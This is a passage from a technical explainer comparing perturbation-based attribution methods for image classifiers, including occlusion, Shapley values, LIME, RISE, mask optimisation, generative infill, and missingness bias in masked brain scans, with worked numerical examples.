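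The method fails on small variations of this example. In "1 OR 1", either feature alone preserves the output, so the output never drops and both scores are again zero. The method succeeds on max(1, 1, 0) only because the input includes a third feature that can't preserve the output by itself. For the input (1, 0, 0), with absent features set to 0, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so two features that contribute nothing each get half the score of the feature that produces the entire output.

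Rearranging the formula gives each score as f(xᵢ alone) / (n − 1) plus a constant that is the same for every feature. The method therefore ranks features by the output each produces on its own, and only the ranking is informative. This is still useful for a photograph, where most background patches would produce little output on their own.

For images, Gu and Tresp cut out a 20 by 20 pixel patch, enlarge it to fill the network's 224 by 224 input and classify the result, then move the patch by 5 pixels and repeat. This requires 41 × 41 = 1,681 runs. With VGG it took 43 seconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with 87 minutes for prediction difference analysis. Cropping out the rest of the photograph, rather than painting over it, avoids having to choose a fill colour, but the network must recognise a fragment magnified about 11 times. Gu and Tresp acknowledge that the method works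 best with networks that tolerate changes of scale and position, and that it is unsuitable for handwritten digits.

They tested the method on 1,000 photographs by replacing one 9 by 9 patch at the peak of each map with a constant colour and measuring the fall in log-odds. The method beat both LIME and prediction difference analysis. But replacing one patch is itself a single removal, so the test is least informative on saturated photographs, where no single removal changes the output.

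### Shapley values

Štrumbelj and Kononenko concluded that one has to observe the output for every subset of the features. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is what feature i adds to S.

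For max(1, 1, 0) with absent features set to 0, whichever of x₁ and x₂ is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each is added before the other in half of the orders, so the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Both features in "1 OR 1" also get 0.5, so Shapley values work in this case too, where contextual prediction difference analysis fails.

Averaging over absent values changes these numbers too. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, they become 0.083, 0.083 and −0.042. The third is negative because learning that x₃ is 0 lowers the expected output from 0.875 to 0.75 when nothing else is known. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the actual output and the expected output with no features known, which is 0.125 here.

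The cost is the main obstacle. The number of subsets doubles with each feature, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore estimate each value by sampling:

1. Put the features in a random order and draw a random replacement input.
2. Build an input that takes the features before i in this order from the original and all the others from the replacement.
3. Build a second input that also takes feature i from the original.
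4. Run the model on both inputs and record the difference.
5. Repeat and average the differences.

The error depends on how much the differences vary, not on the number of features. In the worst case, keeping the error below 0.01 for 99 per cent of the scores takes about 65,000 samples per feature. An image with 50 superpixels would then need 6.5 million runs, because each sample takes two runs. In their experiments, about 1,000 samples per feature gave a reasonably low error, which would mean 100,000 runs for the same image. They considered the method less suitable for models with several hundred features, and an image has far more pixels than that.

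*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes a shortcut for computing exact Shapley values when a function returns the largest of its inputs. The method sorts the inputs and works out how likely each is to raise the maximum, which takes time proportional to the square of the number of inputs. No such shortcut exists for a deep network as a whole.

### Is occlusion an estimate of the Shapley value?

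Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate based on a single subset, the one containing all the other features. They add that the estimate is unbiased when the features inside the patch are independent of those outside it.

The max example contradicts the second statement. Let each of the three features be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Removing x₁ from (1, 1, 0) leaves the output unchanged in every sample, so taking more samples still gives x₁ an attribution of zero. Its Shapley value, however, is 0.083, or 0.5 if absent features are set to 0. The two differ because a feature's effect can depend on which other features are present, even when the features are independent.

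Attribution methods are guaranteed to agree when the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate contributions from each feature. Adding a feature then changes the output by the same amount whatever else is present, so its contribution can be measured correctly against any subset of the other features. Blücher and colleagues prove this for prediction difference analysis on linear models with independent features. With a fixed baseline, the features don't need to be independent. For example, if the output is x₁ + x₂ and x₂ is always a copy of x₁, then for the input (1, 1) and a baseline of 0, occlusion and Shapley values both give each feature a score of 1.

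Drawing one subset at random with the Shapley weights would give an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value for any model. Occlusion always uses the same subset, which has a weight of only 1/50 in the average when there are 50 superpixels.

### LIME: fitting a linear model to many masks

For an image, the LIME method of Ribeiro and colleagues works as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels.
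2. Choose at random how many superpixels to keep, then choose which ones. Turn the rest grey.
3. Run the network on the edited image and record the probability of the class.
4. Give the edited image the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. After many such images, select up to K superpixels with a Lasso model and fit a linear model to them by weighted least squares. Its coefficients are the relevance scores.

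They used K = 10 for the photograph of the dog with the guitar, and explaining each Inception prediction took about 10 minutes. When Petsiuk and colleagues later ran LIME for comparison, they used 1,000 edited images per explanation, the number in LIME's published code.

A simplified version shows what the weighting does to max(1, 1, 0). Suppose that we set absent features to 0, use each of the eight possible masks once and multiply a mask's weight by a number ω for every feature it hides. The fitted coefficients, with a constant term in the linear model, are

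x₁ and x₂: ω / (1 + ω), x₃: 0

With ω = 1, all masks count equally and x₁ and x₂ each score 0.5. With ω = 0.5 they each score 0.33, and with ω = 0.1 only 0.09. A very small ω narrows the neighbourhood so that almost all the weight goes to images with at most one feature missing, and the scores approach zero, which is what occlusion gives. Whether LIME detects saturated features therefore depends on ω, which most readers of a relevance map never see.

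Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may not describe a network that is highly non-linear even near the input, and they suggest checking how well the linear model fits. They also describe a problem that no choice of σ would solve: if a network labels sepia photographs "retro", the presence or absence of superpixels can't explain its decision, because the tint is everywhere.

Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's own weights do not produce Shapley values and worked out which weights do. For a mask that leaves s of n features visible, the weight is

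π = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from n. The weight is infinite for the original and for the fully masked input, which forces the linear model to match the network exactly on both. For max(1, 1, 0), the fit gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. They call the method Kernel SHAP. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the choice between these weights and LIME's strongly affects how a non-linear effect is divided among the features.

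Kernel SHAP fits all the scores together, so it uses each run more efficiently than sampling orders does, but the exact version still needs a run for every mask. The package *shapr* (2025) therefore samples masks in proportion to their total weight, and always includes the original input and the fully masked one. The linear fit is perfect for an additive model, but for any other model, as *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains, it can only summarise each feature's average contribution.

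### RISE: averaging over random masks

RISE needs neither superpixels nor a fitted model. Petsiuk and colleagues define the relevance of a pixel as the average output over all random masks that leave it visible. For a 224 by 224 image, the procedure is:

1. Create a 7 by 7 grid and set each cell to 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, blending neighbouring cells so that the mask has no sharp edges.
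3. Cut out a 224 by 224 area at a random position.
4. Multiply the image by this mask, which darkens the hidden parts to zero, and run the network.
5. Multiply the mask by the probability of the class and add it to a running total.
6. After N masks, divide the total by N and by the average value of a mask, which is 0.5.

The experiments used 4,000 masks for VGG and 8,000 for ResNet-50. The masks come from a coarse grid because masking pixels independently could change the output erratically and would require far more samples to cover the possible masks.

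For max(1, 1, 0), the output is 1 whenever x₁ or x₂ is visible, so both score 1. When x₃ is visible, the output is 1 unless the mask hides both of the others, so x₃ scores 0.75. A feature that contributes nothing therefore gets a high score, only 0.25 below the features that matter.

This difference shrinks quickly as redundancy increases. Suppose ten features are 1 and one is 0. The table gives the score of a feature at 1, then that of the feature at 0. Absent features are set to 0.

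| Method | Two features at 1, one at 0 | Ten features at 1, one at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Contextual prediction difference analysis | 0.5 and 0 | 0.1 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0 | 0.1 and 0 |
| RISE | 1 and 0.75 | 1 and 0.999 |

With ten sufficient features, a random mask hides all of them only once in 1,024 draws on average, so the output almost never falls under RISE. The gap of 0.001 would also be too small to distinguish from sampling noise. With 4,000 masks, chance makes some features visible slightly more often than others, which alone shifts their scores by about 0.016. Petsiuk and colleagues report that RISE sometimes produces noisy maps and attribute this partly to sampling.

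Shapley values work better here because they give as much total weight to nearly empty inputs as to nearly complete ones. But each feature's share still shrinks as the number of sufficient features grows. If 50 patches of stripes each suffice for "zebra", each gets 0.02, and a single patch of background that adds 0.03 would look more important than any of them.

### Most of the averaged images are heavily masked

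Occlusion keeps nearly all of the photograph, but these averages come mostly from images with large parts missing. In RISE, each mask hides half of the 49 cells on average. Only about one mask in 4,000 hides fewer than a quarter of them, so the 4,000 masks used for VGG are expected to include about one that light.

Sampling orders for Shapley values also hides half of the features on average. With 50 superpixels, about four out of five runs hide more than a fifth of them. Kernel SHAP gives about 23 per cent of its total finite weight to masks that leave one superpixel visible or hide only one, but half of that weight goes to almost blank images. LIME can reduce the weight of heavily masked images by narrowing its neighbourhood, but it then misses saturated features.

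The averages are therefore only as reliable as the network's predictions on images unlike any it was trained on, and the masked brain scans discussed below show how wrong those predictions can be. Even when the predictions are sensible, an average over random masks measures how much a patch helps when only fragments of the photograph are visible, whereas occlusion measures whether the decision depends on the patch when everything else is visible.

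### Separating single effects from interactions

Blücher and colleagues argue that a zero score for each feature is not a mistake, because once x₂ is known to be 1, the value of x₁ makes no difference. In their view, the missing information is in the interaction between the features, which scores for individual features cannot show. Their version of prediction difference analysis, PredDiff, measures this interaction separately.

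Let R(A) be the relevance of feature A, and R(A, B) the relevance of A and B removed together. For a model whose output is a number such as a price, the joint effect is

J(A, B) = R(A, B) − R(A) − R(B)

If two features contribute separately, their joint effect is zero. In max(1, 1, 0), let x₁ and x₂ be the two 1s, and let absent features be set to 0. Removing either one alone doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it by 1, so their joint effect is 1. If absent features are instead set to 0 or 1 with equal probability, the joint effect is 0.25.

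The same numbers give the effect of a feature once its partner is gone, which Blücher and colleagues call the shielded main effect:

R(A | B removed) = R(A, B) − R(B)

This is 1 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. These add up to 2, but the output fell by only 1, and a shielded joint effect of −1 accounts for the difference. Shapley values split that −1 equally between the features, leaving each with 0.5, which hides that either feature can substitute for the other.

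For classifiers, Blücher and colleagues measure relevance as a difference in log-probabilities and sample the replacements for the two features separately. Otherwise, a correlation between the features in the data could look like an interaction in the network.

One experiment applied PredDiff to a VGG network trained to recognise bird species, using five randomly selected photographs divided into superpixels. The strongest joint effects occurred between superpixels that were already highly relevant individually, while randomly chosen superpixels interacted little. Some strong interactions linked regions far apart in the image. Five photographs are a small sample, but they show that joint effects can be measured on real images without evaluating every subset of superpixels.

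Fifty superpixels form 1,225 pairs. To save computation, Blücher and colleagues measure only some of them, starting from the superpixels with the highest relevance and looking for their partners. This gives no starting point in a saturated photograph, because all of the relevant superpixels may score close to zero.

Pairs are also not enough when more than two features are each sufficient on their own. For max(1, 1, 1), removing any two features leaves the output at 1, so every pair has a joint effect of zero, and the output changes only when all three are removed. Blücher and colleagues extend the formula to larger groups, but 50 superpixels contain 19,600 groups of three and more than 10 billion groups of ten. The zebra's stripes could cover more than ten superpixels, and PredDiff has no way to find the right group except by trying them.

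## Searching for the smallest region that decides the output, and choosing what fills it

In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) use optimisation to find the group of features that matters, rather than trying one group after another. They mask part of the photograph, run the network on the result and use gradients to adjust the mask until covering a small region is enough to suppress the class.

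### Learning a mask

The mask m gives each pixel u a number between 0 and 1. At m(u) = 1 the pixel keeps its original value x(u), at m(u) = 0 the fill replaces it completely, and values in between give a mixture. Fong and Vedaldi tried three fills:

- a constant, the average colour μ, which turns the pixel into m(u)·x(u) + (1 − m(u))·μ;
- random noise, which takes the place of μ in the same formula;
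- a blur that widens as m(u) falls, up to a standard deviation of 10 pixels.

Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal ruins the prediction. It minimises

λ Σ (1 − m(u)) + f(x edited with m)

where f is the probability of the class, the sum is the removed area and λ is the price of removing one pixel. The "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that supports the prediction when everything else is gone. It minimises

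λ Σ m(u) − f(x edited with m)

In the earlier example of max(1, 1, 0), with absent features set to 0, the deletion game's objective is 1 when nothing is removed, 1 + λ when x₁ alone is removed, and 2λ when x₁ and x₂ are both removed. If λ is below 0.5, removing both minimizes the objective, so the game finds the two features that removing one at a time misses. The preservation game keeps only one of them, chosen arbitrarily, because keeping both would add λ to its objective without raising the output. For the photograph of two zebras, a preservation mask might show part of one animal and lead the reader to think that the other played no role.

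The answer also depends on λ. If each of ten features suffices on its own, removing all of them adds a penalty of 10λ, so any λ above 0.1 gives an empty mask.

The search takes 300 steps per image, each with a forward and a backward pass, so it needs computation of the same order as the 442 runs of occlusion in PyTorch's tutorial. Unlike occlusion, it requires the network's gradients, although the paper's title uses the term "black boxes". The search may also end with a good mask that isn't the smallest possible.

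### Why an unconstrained mask finds artefacts

This objective is not enough by itself. Fong and Vedaldi's mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup in one photograph. In another, it left a pole intact and added sharp patterns to the sky. The network, GoogLeNet, no longer classified either picture correctly, but the masks hardly explain why it had classified them correctly before.

They work much like adversarial examples, which are images with small, calculated changes that make a network misclassify them. A linear model shows why this is easy. Suppose that each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image has a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and that the mask moves a pixel's value by 0.01 towards the fill. For about half of the pixels, this lowers the score. A mask that fades only those pixels lowers it by

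25,088 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 2.5

although no single pixel changes visibly. Fading all the pixels equally would typically change the score by only about 0.02, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel.

The remedy is to stop the mask from picking out individual pixels. Fong and Vedaldi learn a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, 784 instead of 50,176, and enlarge it eightfold. They also penalise differences between neighbouring mask values. Finally, they add jitter, a random shift of a few pixels between photograph and mask, so a pattern that works only in exact alignment loses its effect on average. The full objective is

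λ₁ Σ (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ Σ |∇m(u)|³ + average over shifts of f(shifted x edited with m)

where ∇m(u) measures how quickly the mask changes around pixel u. For most experiments they used the blur, which produces sharp contrasts less easily than noise or a constant colour.

As a check, they simplified the learned masks into on/off shapes and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs with all three fills. The class score fell quickly with each fill, even though the optimiser had used the blur to learn the masks. This is decent evidence that the masks mark regions that matter and not just patterns that confuse the network.

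Some of the regions were unexpected. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon, and editing the picture by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. On a photograph of a truck, a rival method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of the class from 0.717 to 0.850. Fong and Vedaldi also compared eyes and feet in 3,558 photographs of animals from 76 classes and found the eyes more relevant on average in every class.

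The masks did less well in the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a relevance map lies on the object. They scored 37.5 per cent on a collection of crowded scenes, against 44.5 per cent for occlusion. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected the masks to do well, since the smallest decisive region can be a misleading cue outside the object. They also noticed that the penalties gave poor masks for very small objects.

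### Fixing the area in advance

Setting λ₁ and λ₂ means deciding how much probability to give up for a smaller area and how much for a smoother outline, and nothing in the problem determines either value. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, avoid the trade-off by fixing the area. For a given share a of the image, they look for the mask that maximises the class's logit when everything outside it is blurred, and call the result an extremal perturbation. They repeat the search for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent and report the smallest area, a*, at which the logit is at least as high as for the original photograph.

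Holding the area constant during gradient descent takes a trick. They sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with the list that an ideal mask would produce, which is all zeros followed by all ones. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences, with a very large weight. For ten pixels and an area of 20 per cent, the ideal list has eight zeros and two ones. A mask with two pixels at 1 and the rest at 0 has no penalty, wherever the two pixels lie. A mask with all ten values at 0.2 has the same total area but a penalty of

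8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8² = 1.6

The penalty therefore also discourages pixels that are half in and half out.

The mask also no longer needs a penalty to keep it smooth. Each value of a coarse mask spreads into a disc with soft edges, and every pixel takes the largest value that reaches it. Ordinary smoothing would average the values instead, so the mask could never reach 1 in a small region.

On a photograph of a porcupine, keeping only the best 15 per cent of the image gave a higher score than the whole photograph. Blurring the best 20 per cent lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. As far as blurring can test this, roughly the same fifth of the picture was both sufficient and necessary for the class.

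Fong and colleagues also tested whether, for areas below a*, a larger mask always scores at least as high as a smaller one. It did for 98.45 per cent of ImageNet's validation photographs, and they conclude that the network mostly accumulates evidence steadily. However, many photographs may have passed automatically, because with the six areas above, a photograph whose a* is 10 per cent or less has no two smaller areas to compare.

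In the pointing game with VGG, the new masks scored 88.0 per cent on one collection of photographs, compared with 86.9 for RISE. On a harder collection they scored 51.5 per cent, below the 54.2 of Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method.

Fong and colleagues point out that one extremal mask describes a whole family, because no smaller mask achieves the same score. This holds only among smooth masks, with a blur as the fill, and if the optimiser found the best mask at each area. The six areas take 1,600 steps each, or 9,600 in total, 32 times as many as the 2017 method.

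### FIDO: letting a generator fill the gap

Because partly blurred photographs are out-of-distribution, *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) replaces the blur with infill that another network generates to match the rest of the picture. The method is called FIDO because it fills in the "dropout", the pixels it drops.

They take over two definitions from Dabkowski and Gal (2017), which correspond to the deletion and preservation games. The smallest deletion region is the smallest part of the image whose replacement destroys the decision. The smallest supporting region is the smallest part that suffices for it. With s for the log-odds of the class, FIDO minimises the average of

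s(filled image) + λ × (number of pixels replaced)

to find the former, and the average of

−s(filled image) + λ × (number of pixels kept)

to find the latter. Both are averages over random masks. A generator has to know exactly which pixels are missing, so half-removed pixels are no use to it. FIDO therefore draws on/off masks and learns a probability θ(u) for each pixel. For the supporting region, it works as follows:

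1. Set θ(u) to 0.5 everywhere, on a 56 by 56 grid that FIDO later enlarges to the size of the image.
2. Draw a batch of masks, keeping each pixel with probability θ(u).
3. Have the generator fill the dropped pixels, given the ones that remain.
4. Run the classifier on the filled images and compute the objective.
5. Adjust θ with an approximate gradient, and repeat from step 2 for 300 batches.

The final θ is the relevance map. Computing it for one photograph takes about a minute on a graphics processor. FIDO has a similar aim to prediction difference analysis, which uses Gaussian patches, but FIDO can remove separate regions of any shape at once.

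Chang and colleagues preferred the supporting region for their experiments because the deletion region produced more artefacts. They suspect this happens because a class's score is too easy to lower. An ImageNet classifier has 999 wrong classes, and a meaningless pattern that raises the score of any of them can lower the right one's score, whereas few patterns raise the score of one chosen class by accident.

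### Six infills compared

Chang and colleagues ran FIDO with six fills on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, using a ResNet classifier. Two of the fills, the mean colour and random colours, ignored the surrounding pixels, and a third only blurred the image. The other three used the remaining pixels. They were an average of the neighbours, a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it) and CA-GAN, a more powerful inpainting network.

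One measure was the box error, the share of photographs in which a box around the map failed to overlap sufficiently with a box drawn by a person. The other was the saliency metric. It crops the photograph to the map's box, enlarges the crop and computes

ln(share of the image in the crop, at least 0.05) − ln(probability of the class)

A crop covering a quarter of the image scores 0 if the class probability is 0.25, and about −1.2 if it is 0.8. Lower is better for both measures.

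| Fill | Box error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of neighbours | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| CA-GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

CA-GAN is the best fill by the saliency metric and the worst by box error. Even the lowest box error is no real success, since placing a box in the middle of every picture gives an error of 46.9 per cent without using the network. Chang and colleagues reply that their maps mark small, informative regions and need not fill the large boxes that people draw. That is fair, but the saliency metric favours small regions because it penalises area. The results show that generated infill leads to compact regions that the classifier still recognises when enlarged, but they don't establish whether these maps are more faithful.

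A further test on 1,000 photographs separates the fill from the search. The entries are saliency metrics:

| Search | Blur | CA-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 1.097 | 0.535 |
| FIDO | 0.763 | −0.092 |

Each change helped, and combining them helped most. But the score of 0.535 is the best of eight results. Fong and Vedaldi's mask has intermediate values, so Chang and colleagues had to choose a threshold below which a pixel counted as missing. At the worst threshold, the score was 1.426. A better generator can make the explanation worse if the search is unsuitable.

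### An inpainter inside three older methods

Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, tested whether generated infill also improves existing methods. They used the inpainting network DeepFill to fill the removed regions in occlusion, LIME and mask search. They tested two ResNet-50 classifiers, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365, a collection of scenes, with 2,000 correctly classified photographs for each.

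They began by checking how well each fill removes an object. In 1,000 photographs of birds, they replaced the whole bird and asked another classifier, Inception, for the class:

| What replaces the bird | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

According to the paper's summary, blurred or greyed birds remain three times as recognisable as inpainted ones. That figure matches the result for blur, but the ratio for grey is 1.5, and noise removed more evidence than inpainting did. A grey or blurred patch in the shape of a bird keeps the bird's outline, which may explain part of the difference.

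A more basic problem is that blurring can fail to remove the evidence for a class. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire photographs as heavily as Fong and Vedaldi had, the probability of the correct class still averaged 0.32, and in one example it was 0.93. The deletion game is of little use on a photograph like that one, because even blurring the whole image doesn't change the prediction.

Simply adding DeepFill to Fong and Vedaldi's method did not give more accurate maps in preliminary tests. Agarwal and Nguyen therefore changed the search as well. Their version starts with nothing removed, removes the two mask pixels with the strongest gradients at each step, and stops when the class probability has fallen to chance. It has no smoothness penalty and no jitter. For ImageNet, the results without and with inpainting were as follows, and lower is better throughout:

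| Method | Box error | Deletion test | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 41.9% → 38.95% | 0.200 → 0.177 | 0.377 → 0.312 |
| LIME | 28.05% → 26.55% | 0.136 → 0.117 | 0.119 → 0.116 |
| Stepwise mask search | 24.4% → 24.03% | 0.153 → 0.131 | 0.089 → 0.054 |

All nine figures improved, though some only slightly. Occlusion with inpainting still located objects about as badly as a box around the whole image, which has an error of roughly 39 per cent. In mask search, most of the improvement came from the new search procedure, which reduced the box error from 29.35 to 24.4 per cent. The inpainter reduced it by another 0.37 points. The paper's text ranks mask search with inpainting first in the deletion test, but LIME with inpainting has the lower score.

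The deletion figures are the more convincing part of the table because the inpainted versions did better even though the deletion test replaced pixels with zeros instead of inpainting them.

Inpainting also made some maps more stable. LIME chooses its masks at random, so two runs on one photograph give different maps. With 150 superpixels and 500 masks, Agarwal and Nguyen found an average rank correlation of only 0.16 between such maps. Inpainting raised it to 0.38. They trace the instability to the grey superpixels. The classifier labelled about a fifth of grey-masked images "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom), so many masks gave the true class a score near zero no matter what they hid.

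Inpainting did not always help. When the size of occlusion's square varied from 5 to 53 pixels, inpainting made the maps more alike in structure but lowered their rank correlation from 0.40 to 0.32. For many photographs of birds and medium-sized objects, ordinary LIME was more stable than LIME with inpainting.

Agarwal and Nguyen also disagree with Chang and colleagues about whether to use the deletion game or the preservation game. DeepFill was trained to fill holes in a scene, but the preservation game can leave it with little more than the object, so that it has to generate the scene itself. When they tried this on 50 photographs of birds, DeepFill painted feathers and beaks into the background. FIDO also scored worse than their stepwise search on all three measures, but the two methods search differently, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the choice of game. Both objections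 seem sound to me within their limits, since a search can exploit flaws in the classifier under the deletion game and flaws in the generator under the preservation game.

### When the surroundings reveal the object

One of Agarwal and Nguyen's photographs shows a railway freight car, which the classifier recognises with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a small grey square lowers the probability to 0.391, so that patch has a relevance of 0.44. When DeepFill fills the same hole, it uses the rest of the car to restore the missing section, and the probability falls less. If the restoration were perfect, every patch of the car would have zero relevance, as the patches of open sky do under conditional sampling.

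Mask search can avoid this by enlarging the hole until too little is left for the generator to reconstruct the object. In the freight car photograph, the search removed the whole car, and the probability dropped substantially. But the enlarged region may include pixels that the generator uses and the classifier does not.

The model with two correlated features makes this visible. It reads x₁ and ignores x₂, a perfect copy of x₁, and the input is (1, 1). The smallest regions are:

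| Search | Absent features set to 0 | Absent features filled from context |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest region to remove | x₁ | x₁ and x₂ together |
| Smallest region to keep | x₁ | either x₁ or x₂ |

With a fixed fill, both searches identify the feature the model uses. A perfect generator restores x₁ from x₂, as conditional sampling does, so removing x₁ alone doesn't change the output, and keeping x₂ alone is enough to preserve it.

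FIDO's map of a tench, a freshwater fish, highlights part of the surrounding net, and Chang and colleagues suggest that the classifier uses the net as a clue. That may well be right, since a network can learn that association from photographs of caught fish. But the map could also include a piece of net because it leads the generator to paint a fish next to it. Keeping the same pixels and filling the rest with grey would help distinguish the two explanations, though grey has its own side effects.

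Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the generator limits their method, and they expect it to improve as generators do. Better generators should produce fewer stray beaks, but they will also be better at restoring a removed object from its surroundings, so they will not solve the problem of the freight car.

A generator can also reproduce biases in its training data. Agarwal and Nguyen used versions of DeepFill trained on the same datasets as the classifiers. If every wolf in such a dataset stood in snow, the inpainter would probably fill a hole beside a wolf with more snow, and the map would not reveal the classifier's reliance on snow, the flaw that Ribeiro and colleagues' students had spotted. Prediction difference analysis averages over several samples, but Agarwal and Nguyen's method uses only one filled image per mask, so its score depends on which of many plausible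 fills the generator produces.

Inpainting also adds computing time. DeepFill takes 0.2 seconds to fill a 512 × 512 pixel image on a graphics processor. At that speed, Agarwal and Nguyen's version of occlusion, with 66 × 66 = 4,356 positions, would need almost 15 minutes of inpainting per photograph, and LIME with 1,000 masks would need more than three minutes. Smaller images should take less time, but the generator can easily need more computation than the classifier it helps to explain.

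More recent work uses diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise over many steps. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses one, Stable Diffusion, to test relevance maps instead of making them. It repaints the most relevant 10 to 50 per cent of a photograph and measures how far the prediction moves towards the classifier's second most likely class. Stable Diffusion repaints scattered single pixels poorly, so the metric works with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It also uses only classes that Stable Diffusion can paint. When more than 50 per cent of the image is repainted, Stable Diffusion often produces the second class by adding another object. The prediction would then change because of the added object, even if the removed region did not matter.

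## Masked brain scans: errors caused by the masking itself

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong used a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches, to classify MRI scans of the brain. The network correctly predicted "tumour" for one complete scan, and it still did so when only some of the relevant patches remained. But when they blacked out irrelevant patches, it predicted "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

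Some patches of these scans are black even without masking, so black was not a new input for the network. Predictions shifted towards "healthy" across the data, so the effect was not a fluke of a single scan. The shift occurred even when Sridhar and colleagues did not mask the centre of the image, where tumours are most likely to be.

Such errors distort every score computed from masked images. Suppose the probability of "tumour" is 0.95 for a complete scan, 0.10 with five patches of healthy tissue blacked out, and 0.05 with the tumour blacked out as well. Blacking out the healthy patches lowers the probability by 0.85, so their joint relevance is 0.85. Blacking out the tumour next gives it a relevance of only 0.05. LIME, RISE and Kernel SHAP run the network mostly on heavily masked images, so they can underrate the tumour and overrate its surroundings in the same map. Averaging over more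 masks doesn't remove the error, because it is systematic.

### Measuring the shift

Missingness bias is a systematic shift in a network's predictions caused by the masking itself. Sridhar and colleagues measure it by comparing how often the network predicts each class on complete and on masked inputs:

bias = Σ q_c · log(q_c / p_c), summed over all classes c

Here p_c is the share of complete inputs for which the network predicts class c, and q_c is the same share for inputs in which each feature is masked at random with a fixed probability. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical.

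For example, suppose a network predicts "tumour" for 50 of 100 complete scans and "healthy" for the other 50. After masking, it predicts "tumour" for 20 and "healthy" for 80. With natural logarithms, the bias is

0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) = −0.183 + 0.376 = 0.193

The measure uses only the total for each class, so opposite errors can cancel. If masking turned 30 "tumour" predictions into "healthy" and 30 "healthy" predictions into "tumour", the totals would still be 50 and 50 and the bias would be zero, even though 60 predictions had changed. A positive value doesn't always indicate an error either, because random masks sometimes cover the tumour, and "healthy" is then a reasonable answer. The KL divergence can't separate this real loss of information from the effect of the black squares.

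### Leaving out patches altogether

The term comes from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of ordinary photographs. The study compared a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a vision transformer of similar size, ViT-S, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. It removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels; a 224 by 224 image has 196 of them.

The researchers painted the patches black for ResNet-50 but could leave them out for ViT-S. A vision transformer turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers work on a set of tokens of any size, so a token can be dropped while the others keep their positions. This is an exception to the rule that something must fill the place of a removed region.

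When patches of a flatworm photograph were blacked out, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were removed. ViT-S predicted "flatworm" twice and "sea slug" once. Over the whole set of images, with half of each blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while ViT-S's predictions stayed spread over the classes. Agarwal and Nguyen had seen labels like ResNet-50's on grey-masked images.

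Blacking out half an image also removes information, so Jain and colleagues removed the least conspicuous patches first. ResNet-50's predictions still changed quickly, and by the time a quarter of the image was black, they were largely unrelated to the original ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. ViT-S's predictions mostly stayed the same or changed to a related class.

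Masking with the average colour, one random colour per image or random colours per pixel gave similar results to masking with black. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly make out what many fully blurred photographs showed, so part of the improvement may come from removing less information. Using superpixels or other patch sizes didn't solve the problem either, although very large patches reduced it.

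The transformer's advantage comes partly from its architecture and partly from dropping tokens. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for ViT-S too, it was much less biased than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. However, a token is either present or absent, so dropping tokens can't remove half a patch. To remove a superpixel, Jain and colleagues had to drop every token it touched. Token dropping doesn't work at all for Fong and Vedaldi's masks, because they have intermediate values.

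### Eight colours, eight explanations

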